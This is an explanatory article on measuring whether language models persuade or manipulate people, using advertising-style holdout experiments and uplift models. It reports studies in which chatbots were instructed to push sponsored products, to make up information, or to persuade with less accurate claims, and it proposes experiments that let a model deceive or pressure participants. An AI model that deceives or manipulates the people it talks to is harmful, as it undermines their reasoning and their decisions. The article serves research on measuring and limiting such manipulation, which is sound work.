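# Measuring whether language models manipulate people, using incrementality tests and uplift models from advertising

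## What an incremental effect is and why advertisers randomize

Incrementality tests are experiments that advertisers use to learn how many purchases an advertisement caused. A simple count of people who saw the advertisement and then bought the product includes some who would have bought it anyway. The advertiser therefore withholds the advertisement from a randomly chosen group, called the holdout, and compares what they buy with what everyone else buys. The difference is the incremental effect, also known as uplift or lift. A related technique, uplift modelling, uses data from such experiments to predict whose behaviour an advertisement will change.

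Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise the same problem as advertisements. People discuss elections, products and medical decisions with them, and some later vote, buy or sign something. Anyone who wants to know whether a model sways its users has to ask, for example, how many of the people who signed a petition after discussing it with the model would have signed without the conversation.

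Persuasion is any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or undermines the person's reasoning, for example through deception or pressure. A model that gives a reader accurate reasons to sign a petition might produce as many extra signatures as one that invents a deadline, and the invented deadline might also produce none. A holdout shows whether the model changed a belief or an action. Signature counts can't show whether it did so by manipulation, which requires evidence about how the conversation influenced the person.

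### Potential outcomes and averages

Statisticians put the advertiser's question in terms of potential outcomes. For one person and one action, signing the petition, Y(1) is what the person would do after talking to the model, and Y(0) is what they would do without the conversation. Each is 1 if they would sign and 0 if not. The effect of the conversation on this person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can calculate it, because the person either had the conversation or did not, so one of the two values is always missing.

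Averages are easier to come by. The average treatment effect is the incremental effect averaged over everyone in the experiment:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average. Suppose 2,000 people take part, and a coin toss sends each of them either to a conversation with the model or to the holdout, about 1,000 to each. In the first group 30% sign. In the holdout 20% do. The coin toss has nothing to do with anyone's opinions, so the two groups were equally inclined to sign at the start, give or take chance, and the holdout's 20% is a fair estimate of what the first group would have done without the model. The uplift is 10 percentage points. A marketing report would say that 30% of the people who talked to the model "converted", which is true, but about 200 of those 300 signatures would have come in anyway.

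The same result can be expressed as a percentage of the baseline. An increase of ten points from a baseline of 20% is a relative lift of 50%. Advertising studies often report this relative figure, which can look very large when few people would have acted without seeing the ad.

An average over everyone may hide large differences between groups. The conditional average treatment effect is the average incremental effect among people who share given characteristics:

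τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here X is whatever the experimenter knew about people beforehand, such as age or past behaviour, x is one set of those values, and the vertical bar means "among people for whom". Suppose half the participants in the petition experiment have signed petitions before and the other half are newcomers. Among past signers, 40% sign after the conversation and 38% sign without it. Among newcomers, 20% sign after it and 2% sign without it. The overall rates are still 30% and 20%, but τ is 18 points for newcomers and only 2 points for past signers, even though past signers are more likely to sign.

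Advertisers have lost money by confusing how likely a customer is to buy after receiving an offer with how much the offer changes that likelihood. A conventional "response" model predicts the probability of buying after an offer. An uplift model predicts that probability minus the probability of buying without the offer, which is τ(x) for a yes-or-no outcome. *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* (Radcliffe and Surry, 2011) describes a mailing by US Bank that was profitable when sent to the whole customer base. When the bank mailed only the 30% of customers whom a response model ranked highest, it got almost no extra sales, because those customers would have bought anyway. Mailing a different 30%, chosen by an uplift model, produced 90% of the extra sales that came from mailing everyone. Radcliffe and Surry developed uplift software commercially, so their success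 stories call for some caution. The response model's failure is less surprising, because such a model doesn't predict what customers would do without the offer.

### Four types of customer

If the outcome is yes or no, there are four possible pairs of Y(0) and Y(1), and marketers have a name for each. The names in the table come from *Generating Incremental Sales* (2007), a paper by the consultancy Stochastic Solutions. The last two columns show two invented populations for the petition experiment.

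| Type | Without the conversation | With the conversation | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would act anyway ("sure thing") | signs | signs | 20% | 5% |
| Never acts ("lost cause") | does not sign | does not sign | 70% | 55% |
| Acts only if treated ("persuadable") | does not sign | signs | 10% | 25% |
| Put off by the treatment ("sleeping dog") | signs | does not sign | 0% | 15% |

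In both populations, 30% sign after a conversation (the sure things and the persuadables) and 20% sign in the holdout (the sure things and the sleeping dogs), matching the result above. But the conversation changed what 10% of people did in population A and 40% in population B. The experiment measures only the share of persuadables minus the share of sleeping dogs, so with rates of 30% and 20%, the persuadables could be anything from 10% to 30% of the population. Likewise, the average effect can be zero even if the conversation leads many people to sign, as long as it stops equally many from signing.

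Sleeping dogs exist in practice. Radcliffe and Surry report that a mobile phone company's campaign to keep customers from leaving raised the share who left from 9% to 10%, so it drove away more customers than it persuaded to stay.

Nobody can observe an individual's type, however much data they have. Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, trains uplift models on advertising experiments that cover hundreds of millions of users, with around 1,000 facts about each. Even so, Shi, Grotts and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework and Its Applications* that they have no ground truth to check the predictions against, because they never see both outcomes for one user. An uplift score estimates τ(x), the average effect among people who resemble the user in the recorded facts. A score of 10 points might mean that one in ten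 of these people is persuadable and the rest are indifferent, or that the group resembles population B.

The term "persuasion modeling", an established synonym for uplift modelling, can also mislead. D'Agostino and Lattner, two data scientists who built such models at the firm Civis Analytics, use it for work on book promotions and on getting voters to the polls. A customer who buys only because of a discount is a "persuadable" in this sense. The label means only that the treatment changed what the person did, whether by informing, tempting or deceiving them.

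### Why advertisers distrust comparisons without randomization

A holdout has a cost, since the advertiser gives up the chance to reach everyone in it, and many companies would rather do without one. The usual substitute is to compare people who saw the advertisement with people who happened not to see it. Write W = 1 for people who saw it and W = 0 for people who did not. The gap between the two groups then has two parts:

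E[Y | W = 1] − E[Y | W = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W = 1] + (E[Y(0) | W = 1] − E[Y(0) | W = 0])

The first term on the right is the advertisement's effect on the people who saw it. The second term, in round brackets, is selection bias, which is the gap that would have existed between the two groups if the advertisement had never run. When a coin toss decides who sees the advertisement, the second term is zero apart from chance. Otherwise, it can be any size, positive or negative.

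The online marketplace eBay, for example, paid search engines to show its advertisements above the ordinary results, and people who clicked on them often went on to buy. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran a series of large field experiments at eBay to find out how many of those purchases the advertisements had caused. The true returns were a fraction of what non-experimental estimates had suggested. For brand keywords, meaning searches that include the company's own name, the advertisements had no measurable short-term benefit. This makes sense because most people who type "eBay" into a search engine are already on their way to the site and would get there without the advertisement.

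Advertising experiments on Facebook let researchers measure the error directly. Facebook randomly assigns users to a test group, who may see the campaign, or a control group, who never do. If the advertiser wins the auction for a slot on a control user's screen, Facebook shows the runner-up's ad instead, which the user would have seen if the campaign hadn't existed. Researchers can estimate the effect from the test group alone, as an advertiser without an experiment would, and compare that estimate with the experimental result.

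Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, which appeared in its journal version in 2019, did this for 15 American campaigns from 2015. One of them, a retailer's two-week campaign involving 25.5 million users, shows how the two parts of the formula add up. In the test group 0.045% of users bought something online, against 0.033% in the control group. Only 37% of the test group actually saw an advertisement, so the difference of 0.012 points works out at about 0.033 points for each exposed user. Exposed users bought at a rate of 0.079%, which means that without the campaign they would have bought at a rate of 0.046%, and the relative lift was 73%. (The researchers multiplied all purchase rates by an undisclosed constant to protect the advertisers, which leaves the ratios intact.)

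Now drop the control group. The users in the test group who saw no advertisement bought at a rate of only 0.025%. Set against the exposed users' 0.079%, that gives a gap of 0.054 points, of which 0.033 is the effect of the campaign and 0.021 is selection bias. The apparent lift is about 216%, three times the real one. (The paper gives 316%, which is the ratio of the two rates and not the increase.)

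The exposed users would have bought more even without the advertisement, partly because of activity bias. A person has to be on Facebook to see the advertisement, and people who are online more also shop online more. Facebook's delivery system also learns which users tend to buy and favours them. In the auction, advertisers outbid each other for the users they expect to be good customers.

Statistical corrections for these differences are often badly wrong. If exposed users are older and more active, for example, an analyst can compare them with unexposed users of the same age and activity. Correction worked fairly well for the retailer's campaign, where the best combination of method and data put the lift at 74%. But in a campaign that reached only 6.6% of its test group, the experiment found a lift of 2.4% and the closest corrected estimate was 1,306%. In another, the experiment again found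 2.4%, while every method that used more than age and gender put the effect at a 6% to 14% reduction in purchases. For seven of the 14 campaigns with purchase data, the corrected estimates were consistently off by more than a factor of three.

Gordon and colleagues checked whether matching had made the exposed and unexposed users alike in the characteristics they could observe. The match was good in every campaign, so the check did not reveal the problem, which came from characteristics they could not observe.

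*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022; published in 2023) tested whether more data and better methods would help, using 663 experiments run between November 2019 and March 2020. The data included over 5,000 facts about each user, among them Facebook's own prediction of how likely the user was to respond to the advertisement. One method, stratified matching, groups users by their estimated chance of seeing the advertisement and compares exposed with unexposed users within each group. The other, double machine learning, also predicts each user's purchases and combines the two predictions so that errors in either affect the result less. The table gives the median relative lift for each approach.

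| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Stratified matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both corrections usually improved on the raw comparison, and double machine learning was the better of the two. But in three quarters of the experiments that found a statistically significant effect, the double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the experimental one. Gordon and colleagues attribute this more to the data than to the models. Selection happens auction by auction, and the platform does not record everything that went into each auction.

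These experiments come from large campaigns by advertisers who chose to experiment, on a platform that heavily targets likely buyers, so the errors may be smaller elsewhere. They were smaller in campaigns aimed mostly at people with no earlier contact with the advertiser. But an analyst who has only a non-experimental estimate cannot tell whether their campaign is like the retailer's, where correction worked, or like the one where it gave 1,306%.

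### Why chatbot logs cannot replace an experiment

The evidence above gives reason to doubt that a company could tell from its logs of millions of chatbot conversations whether the model changes minds. That evidence comes from advertisements, not chatbots, but there is a strong argument that it applies to chatbots too. On Facebook, an algorithm largely decides who sees what, whereas chatbot users usually raise the subject themselves. This makes chatbot conversations more like eBay's search advertisements, where what people type reveals what they already intend.

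In the petition example, suppose that 30% of the users who discussed the petition with the model signed it, against 5% of the users who never brought it up. People who ask a chatbot about a petition have already heard of it and care enough to ask. If 20% of them would have signed without the conversation, the model's effect on them is 10 points, and the other 15 points of the 25-point gap are selection bias. The company has the 30% in its logs and might obtain the 5% with some effort, but it can't get the 20% from the logs.

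The bias can also run the other way. People who consult a model about a vaccine may well be more hesitant than people who make an appointment without consulting one. If so, a smaller share of them will get vaccinated even if the model reassures quite a few, and a comparison based on logs would make it look as if the model discouraged vaccination.

A chatbot company has people's own words and not just their clicks, as Facebook did, but this mostly helps it describe the users who raised the subject. The comparison group is the users who did not, and the logs may hold nothing about their views on the petition. The company often lacks data on the outcome as well, since people sign, vote and buy outside the chat window.

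Comparing what a user says at the start of a conversation with what the same user says at the end avoids some of these difficulties, because each person serves as their own comparison. But people often start a conversation because they are making up their minds, and some would have reached the same opinion that evening by reading a newspaper or talking to a friend. The comparison also leaves out users who quit early, and those who stay may be the ones who liked what they were reading.

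Logs can show a model's propensity to manipulate, meaning how often it uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. Counting these techniques requires no holdout. Efficacy is how much the model changes people's beliefs or actions, so measuring it requires comparing what happens when people talk to the model with what would have happened if they hadn't. Logs record only what happens when they do. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, researchers have to randomly assign who talks to the model and who does not.

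## Choosing the comparison condition and the version of the model

The size of the uplift in a chatbot experiment depends on what people in the holdout do instead of talking to the model. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked people to choose an e-book from a large catalogue, after secretly marking a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Of the people who used a chatbot instructed to push the sponsored titles, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page with sponsored titles near the top and 26.8% of those who used a chatbot that showed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally.

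Replacing the search page with the persuasive chatbot added 38.8 points. Replacing it with the neutral chatbot added 4.4 points, which could easily be chance. For a bookseller that already has the neutral chatbot and only changes its instructions, the relevant uplift is 34.4 points. "The effect of the chatbot" could mean any of these figures, and each is right for a different decision.

The notation Y(0) leaves open what a person does instead of the treatment. With several conditions it is clearer to write Y(a) for what the person would do under condition a. The uplift of a over b is then E[Y(a) − Y(b)], and uplifts from the same experiment can be subtracted from each other:

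E[Y(a) − Y(b)] = E[Y(a) − Y(c)] − E[Y(b) − Y(c)]

With the persuasive chatbot as a, the neutral chatbot as b and the search page as c, this gives 34.4 = 38.8 − 4.4. The subtraction is unreliable across experiments, because each average then covers different people, topics and survey questions. A test of whether a chatbot persuades better than a leaflet should therefore include both in one experiment.

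The same applies to broader claims about chatbots. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin recommends always asking "Compared to what?" when someone says chatbots do harm or good.

### What each comparison measures

| What the comparison group gets | What the uplift measures |
|---|---|
| No contact | Everything the conversation changes, including the effect of spending time on the subject |
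| A chat on a neutral topic (active control) | What a persuasive conversation adds to chatting with a machine |
| An unrelated video or public-service advertisement (placebo) | What the treatment adds to taking part and paying attention to something |
| A balanced chat on the same subject | What arguing for one side adds to discussing the subject |
| A static message | What a conversation adds to a piece of persuasive text |
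| One-sided information cards | What a conversation adds to reading one side's case |
| A human persuader | What changes when a model takes over a human's job |
| An earlier model | What changes with a new release |

A control group that has no contact with the model is closest to the advertiser's holdout, and it is the right comparison if people would otherwise have done nothing about the subject. But the uplift then includes effects other than those of the model's arguments, because someone who spends ten minutes discussing a proposed tax may change their mind just by thinking about it. An active control, in which people have a neutral chat about something else, removes the effect of typing to a machine for ten minutes but not the effect of thinking about the tax.

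A balanced chat about the tax deals with that problem but may create another. People who have never heard the case for the tax might find it convincing even if they then hear the case against it, so the comparison group's views could shift too. An experimenter can check this by adding a group that has no conversation. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment with this check in its revised version. After a three-minute balanced chat, people took much the same positions as people who had not chatted (odds ratio 1.03, 90% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.27). The odds are the share who take a position divided by the share who do not, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Either control would therefore have given a similar answer in that experiment.

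Placebos are useful when the treatments come in different formats. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a video of a human advocate, and a third group watched a video unrelated to the issue. Advertisers sometimes use public-service advertisements as placebos.

Static messages and information cards help to show whether the conversation itself matters or only the material in it. The best evidence on this comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by a model instead of talking to it. Messages by OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.1 and 6.9 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations with the same models moved opinions by a further 2.9 and 3.6 points.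 The paper reports these gains as 41% and 52%, although the GPT-4o gain works out at 48% (2.94 on a base of 6.1).

The gain does not come only from the back-and-forth, because the conversations averaged nine minutes and usually contained more material than a 200-word message. A set of one-sided cards, which Google DeepMind has used as a comparison, can hold more material than a short message, which makes the two conditions more similar.

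A human comparison is important for testing whether models add to an existing risk. Political campaigns and salespeople persuaded people long before chatbots did. As Chen and colleagues point out, an experiment that doesn't compare a model with a human or a standard campaign cannot show that the model poses a greater threat than people already do. A model's uplift over no contact might be large, but no larger than that of an ordinary campaign video.

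A company about to release a model may care more about how it compares with the last one. The *Levers* experiments included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which Hackenburg and colleagues believe are the same size and differ only in their later training. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. That comparison leaves out the older version's own effect, which was 8.6 points relative to the control group. If a company compares each release only with the one before, a series of small increases can add up to a large one without any single test looking alarming. The company can avoid this by keeping a no-contact or neutral-chat group in every test.

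### Default behaviour, instructions and training

Researchers need to choose the treatment as carefully as the comparison condition. The same model can answer questions as usual, be told to persuade, or be trained further to be more persuasive. These are different treatments, and their effects can differ widely.

In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, a computer randomly assigned each participant to a model that leaned conservative on that topic, a model that leaned liberal, the balanced chat or no conversation. The researchers had measured the positions of 43 models and chosen the most conservative and the most liberal on each topic. They instructed the leaning model to argue for its side in half of its conditions, and told the same model only to stay on topic and behave naturally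 in the other half. After three minutes of conversation, the participant chose whether to support or oppose the proposal.

Without the instruction, the models had no detectable effect. People who talked to a conservative-leaning model had 0.97 times the odds of taking the conservative side, compared with people who had the balanced chat or no conversation. For liberal-leaning models, the figure was 0.99. With the instruction, the figures were 2.16 and 0.65, so people moved in whichever direction the model argued. Aldahoul and colleagues estimate that the instruction added 10.6 percentage points to the models' influence. Their estimate for uninstructed models was −0.2 points, with a confidence interval that excluded the smallest effect they had said in advance they would consider meaningful.

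The paper also gives an overall effect of 3.5 points, but this is an average over conversations with and without the instruction, so it describes neither kind. The researchers deliberately assigned more conversations to the uninstructed models, whose effect was harder to detect, and a different mix would have produced a different average. An evaluation that combines a model's default and instructed behaviour has the same problem.

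The null result should be fairly reassuring about ordinary use, because the researchers picked models with strong leanings, which should have made an effect easier to find. Still, three minutes is short, and the experiment provides little evidence about a person who asks the same assistant about politics every week. The result also doesn't show that the models can't persuade people, since a single instruction made the same models persuasive.

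The version of the model has to suit the purpose of the test. A capability test estimates what someone, such as a political campaign, a fraudster or the developer, could achieve with the model if they tried. It needs strong elicitation, which means trying hard to get the model's best performance, with good prompts and possibly extra training. If the evaluators try one weak prompt and find a small effect, the prompt may be the main reason the effect is small. A test of a deployed product estimates what happens to its users, so the model should behave as it does in the product. If the evaluators tell it to be as persuasive as possible, they will measure behavior that most users never encounter.

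"Default behaviour" should include any instructions that a business adds. If a bookseller tells its chatbot to push sponsored titles, as Salvi and colleagues did in their experiment, then the product pushes them by default, whatever the underlying model would recommend on its own. Testing the model without those instructions would miss most of the uplift.

### How much prompting and training add

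The *Levers* study is the largest source of evidence on elicitation. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They had to exchange at least two rounds of messages and could exchange up to ten. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

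Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and most of the others described a technique, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or giving plenty of facts and evidence. Models moved people by 8.34 points with the basic prompt and by 10.60 points, or 27% more, with the prompt to give facts and evidence. Some techniques with a good reputation among psychologists, including deep canvassing, did worse than the basic prompt. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the other person's views and listens before making any argument. An evaluator who used only that prompt would have underestimated how persuasive every model could be.

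The researchers also trained models to persuade, in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In reward modelling, they trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 replies, the second model scored them, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

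Imitation made no significant difference. For the open models, meaning those the researchers could retrain, reward modelling added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. The smaller of these, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 to about 9 points, matching or exceeding the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the largest gain from training was 51%. For commercial models, reward modelling added only 0.6 points to an average of 9.8, perhaps because their candidate replies were similar and gave the scoring model less variety to choose from.

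Other changes mattered less. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to build a model came with 1.6 points more persuasion, less than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. Giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.4 points. To see what a determined persuader might achieve, the researchers used machine learning to find the most promising combinations of model, prompt, personal information and training. The 500 conversations it ranked highest moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among participants who disagreed at the start, the figure was 26.1 points.

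A capability test can therefore miss much of a model's ability to persuade. The same experiments would support an estimate of about 8 points or about 16 points, depending on how hard the researchers tried to make the model persuasive. Even 15.9 points may not be the maximum. The reward model chose only between replies to the same prompt, so it could not switch technique during a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that a version that could switch would perform better.

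Stronger elicitation also made the models' claims less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, 30% of their factual claims were rated inaccurate in fact-checking, compared with 16% on average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with the information prompt and 78% of the time with other prompts. The evidence suggests that the inaccurate claims did not cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness did not increase. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Models that make more claims seem to persuade more people and also make more errors.

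### Models against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding human comparison so far. Across four experiments, 6,923 people in Britain had 18,978 typed conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or a model. The first three experiments covered ten political issues, and the models used the information prompt that had worked best in *Levers*. The active control was a chat with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

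The researchers gave the human side several advantages. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers to find the most persuasive ones. They also recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. The table shows, in points on a 100-point scale, how far each human group moved opinions relative to the neutral chat and how much further the models moved them.

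| Human persuaders | Preparation | Uplift over neutral chat | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

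The coaching tool let debaters practise against the model that had beaten them, see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the model would have written in their place. It improved their results by only one point, which was not statistically significant. The lead of 4.1 points comes from the coached debaters' own experiment. Calculated the same way, the lead over uncoached debaters was 6.0 points, while the 4.6 in the table combines three experiments. The models also kept their advantage in nearly all the subgroups the researchers examined.

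The researchers added a restricted version of the model to find out where the advantage came from. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, whereas the unrestricted models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The restricted models averaged 55 words and waited 92 seconds. Their lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

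The restricted models lost their lead over the coached debaters, but they still moved people about as much as the debaters did, which was nearly ten points more than the neutral chat. Message for message, the models were no better than excellent human debaters. The unrestricted models won by getting more material into the conversation, with about 37 checkable claims per conversation compared with 12 for the restricted models. This comparison helps explain the result, but it would be a poor guide to the risk from real products, since companies have little reason to make their chatbots type at human speed.

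The fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, or to a model about a neutral topic. The firm had raised over £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

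Compared with people in the neutral chat, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the model as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The 14.7 pence difference between Claude and the canvassers is more reliable than that ratio, because the ratio depends on a control group of only 341 people. The canvassers' effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, and the ratio would change a great deal across that range.

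Most of the effects faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, its participants received another £1 to divide, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

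The human comparison is also limited to text chat. The software stopped people from pasting in prepared text or writing while they waited for a reply. This kept AI-written text out of the human side, but professional canvassers may be much less persuasive when they can't talk to people face to face. Campaigns do use text chat, and models are at their best there, but the experiments don't show whether a model in a chat window would beat a canvasser at the door.

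### Why earlier studies found parity

A year earlier, the evidence seemed to show no difference in persuasiveness between models and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, so that results on different scales could be combined. The combined g was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

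This conflicts with the later result less than it appears to. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message instead of a conversation, which removes much of the advantage that conversation gave models in *Levers*. About three quarters of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average combines some comparisons that favoured models with others that favoured humans.

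Nearly half of the participants came from the two experiments by Chen and colleagues, which compared a chatbot with human-made videos. In the first, a chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, compared with an unrelated video. A three-minute video of a teacher explaining his support for the policy raised it by 0.349 points. The second experiment used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and the advertisements were slightly more persuasive on the five-point scale. The chatbot was effective even though it only roughly matched the videos. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the teacher each raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points.

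The prompts probably mattered too. Chen and colleagues based theirs largely on training materials for canvassers, which advise listening, building rapport and showing compassion. That was a reasonable choice at the time, but in *Levers* the deep canvassing prompt later did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. The chatbot in Chen and colleagues' first experiment wrote a median of 258 words per conversation, fewer than the models of 2026 wrote in an average reply. Even the models that Hackenburg and colleagues restricted to human speed wrote more than that per conversation, and they only tied with the debaters. The topics, models and human persuaders also differed, so length cannot explain the whole difference in results.

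Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate such influences statistically. When they considered the type of model, the subject and the format together, models did significantly worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations. But they estimated five such differences from 12 results, and they warn that the analysis may have fitted noise. Only an experiment that randomly varies the format, the prompt and the type of human persuader could show how much each contributed.

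## Separating manipulation from persuasion

A lift test measures how much people's behavior changed, not whether they had good reasons to change it. If Claude had invented an emergency in the charity experiment and raised just as much money, the comparison with the neutral chat would have given the same result. To isolate the effect of manipulation, researchers need a definition of it and an experiment that varies only the manipulative part.

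### Process and outcome

Definitions of manipulation differ on whether influence is wrong because of how it works or because of what happens to the person. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) focuses on how it works. The paper defines manipulative output as output likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Rational persuasion can change minds just as much, but it works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Because the definition only requires these effects to be likely, it also covers attempts that fail.

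An outcome account judges influence by whether the person ends up worse off. Good reasons can lead to bad outcomes, as when someone follows sensible advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. People can also benefit from being influenced by bad methods. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits but also shames a client about their body, and the client may well become healthier. Such mixtures of methods are common, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice.

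They also list mechanisms that can make a model more persuasive, including rapport, human-like cues, personalization, deception, emotional pressure and changes to how options are presented. Some of these are harmless in themselves, so a count of persuasive techniques can include some that aren't manipulative. For example, if a user has a history of burnout and a model gives them reasons to take a break, the model is personalizing its argument but not bypassing their reasoning.

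European law combines the two accounts. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour. The techniques must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, cause them to "take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, all these conditions must be met, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

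The phrase "would not have otherwise taken" describes a difference between Y(1) and Y(0), so a holdout provides direct evidence on that part of the definition, but not on the technique or on whether the decision was informed. To judge whether a decision was informed, the Commission looks at whether people understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the system might affect their behaviour. Regulators also don't have to wait for an experiment, because the effects only need to be likely.

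According to the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the guidelines, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it has to explain the system's objectives and how the system works. A chatbot that conceals whom it is working for would not fit that description even if everything it told the user were true, although the prohibition would still require significant harm.

### Randomizing the technique

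An experiment can separate the manipulative part of a model's influence by giving two groups the same model with the same goal under different rules. In one group the model may deceive or pressure people, and in the other it has to stay truthful. With a holdout as well, the total uplift splits into two parts:

E[Y(u) − Y(c)] = E[Y(t) − Y(c)] + E[Y(u) − Y(t)]

Suppose 20% of the holdout group, who talk to neither model, sign a petition, compared with 27% of the people who talk to the truthful model and 30% of those who talk to the unrestricted one. The unrestricted model's total uplift is 10 points. Honest argument would have produced 7 of them, and permission to manipulate adds the other 3.

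Those 3 points measure how much persuasive power manipulation adds, not the share of people whom the model manipulated. Some people who signed because of a lie would also have signed after an honest conversation, so they don't add to the difference. On the process account, the model still wronged them. A model could deceive thousands of people without producing any extra uplift. Similarly, in the *Levers* experiments, the larger Llama model became less accurate but no more persuasive when researchers told it to make things up.

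The coin toss assigns the model an instruction, but the model may not follow it. An unrestricted model might still use only honest arguments, while one told to be truthful might write shorter messages or refuse the task. If the truthful model makes half as many claims, the comparison mixes the effect of lying with the effect of saying more. Researchers can check for these problems by comparing how accurate the model's claims are and how much it says in the two sets of conversations.

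To find out which technique matters, researchers could randomly assign each one, such as false claims, time pressure or appeals to guilt, independently of the others. With three techniques, this creates eight combinations, and every participant contributes to all three estimates. Researchers could also test whether a false claim works only when the model applies pressure too.

Advertising researchers have tried to separate the effects of a message's components without such an experiment. *Estimating Marketing Component Effects* analyses 34 promotional emails that an online clothing retailer sent to more than 1.3 million customers over two months in 2015. Promotions other than price cuts looked slightly better than price cuts on average, but effects varied widely within both groups. Free shipping and free gifts helped, while free returns and half-price shipping hurt. Percentage discounts worked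 well as part of a clearance sale but backfired when attached to particular products.

The retailer had used customer data to choose who got which email, so the researchers adjusted for that data. For one pair of emails, skipping this adjustment reversed the conclusion about which worked better. Even with the adjustment, some estimates rest on little data. Only one of the 34 emails offered half-price shipping, for example, so separating that offer's effect from the effect of everything else in the email depends heavily on the statistical model. A chatbot's techniques are even harder to separate because it chooses its words during the conversation, whereas the retailer wrote each subject line before the customer responded.

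### Conspiracy theories with and without a truthfulness rule

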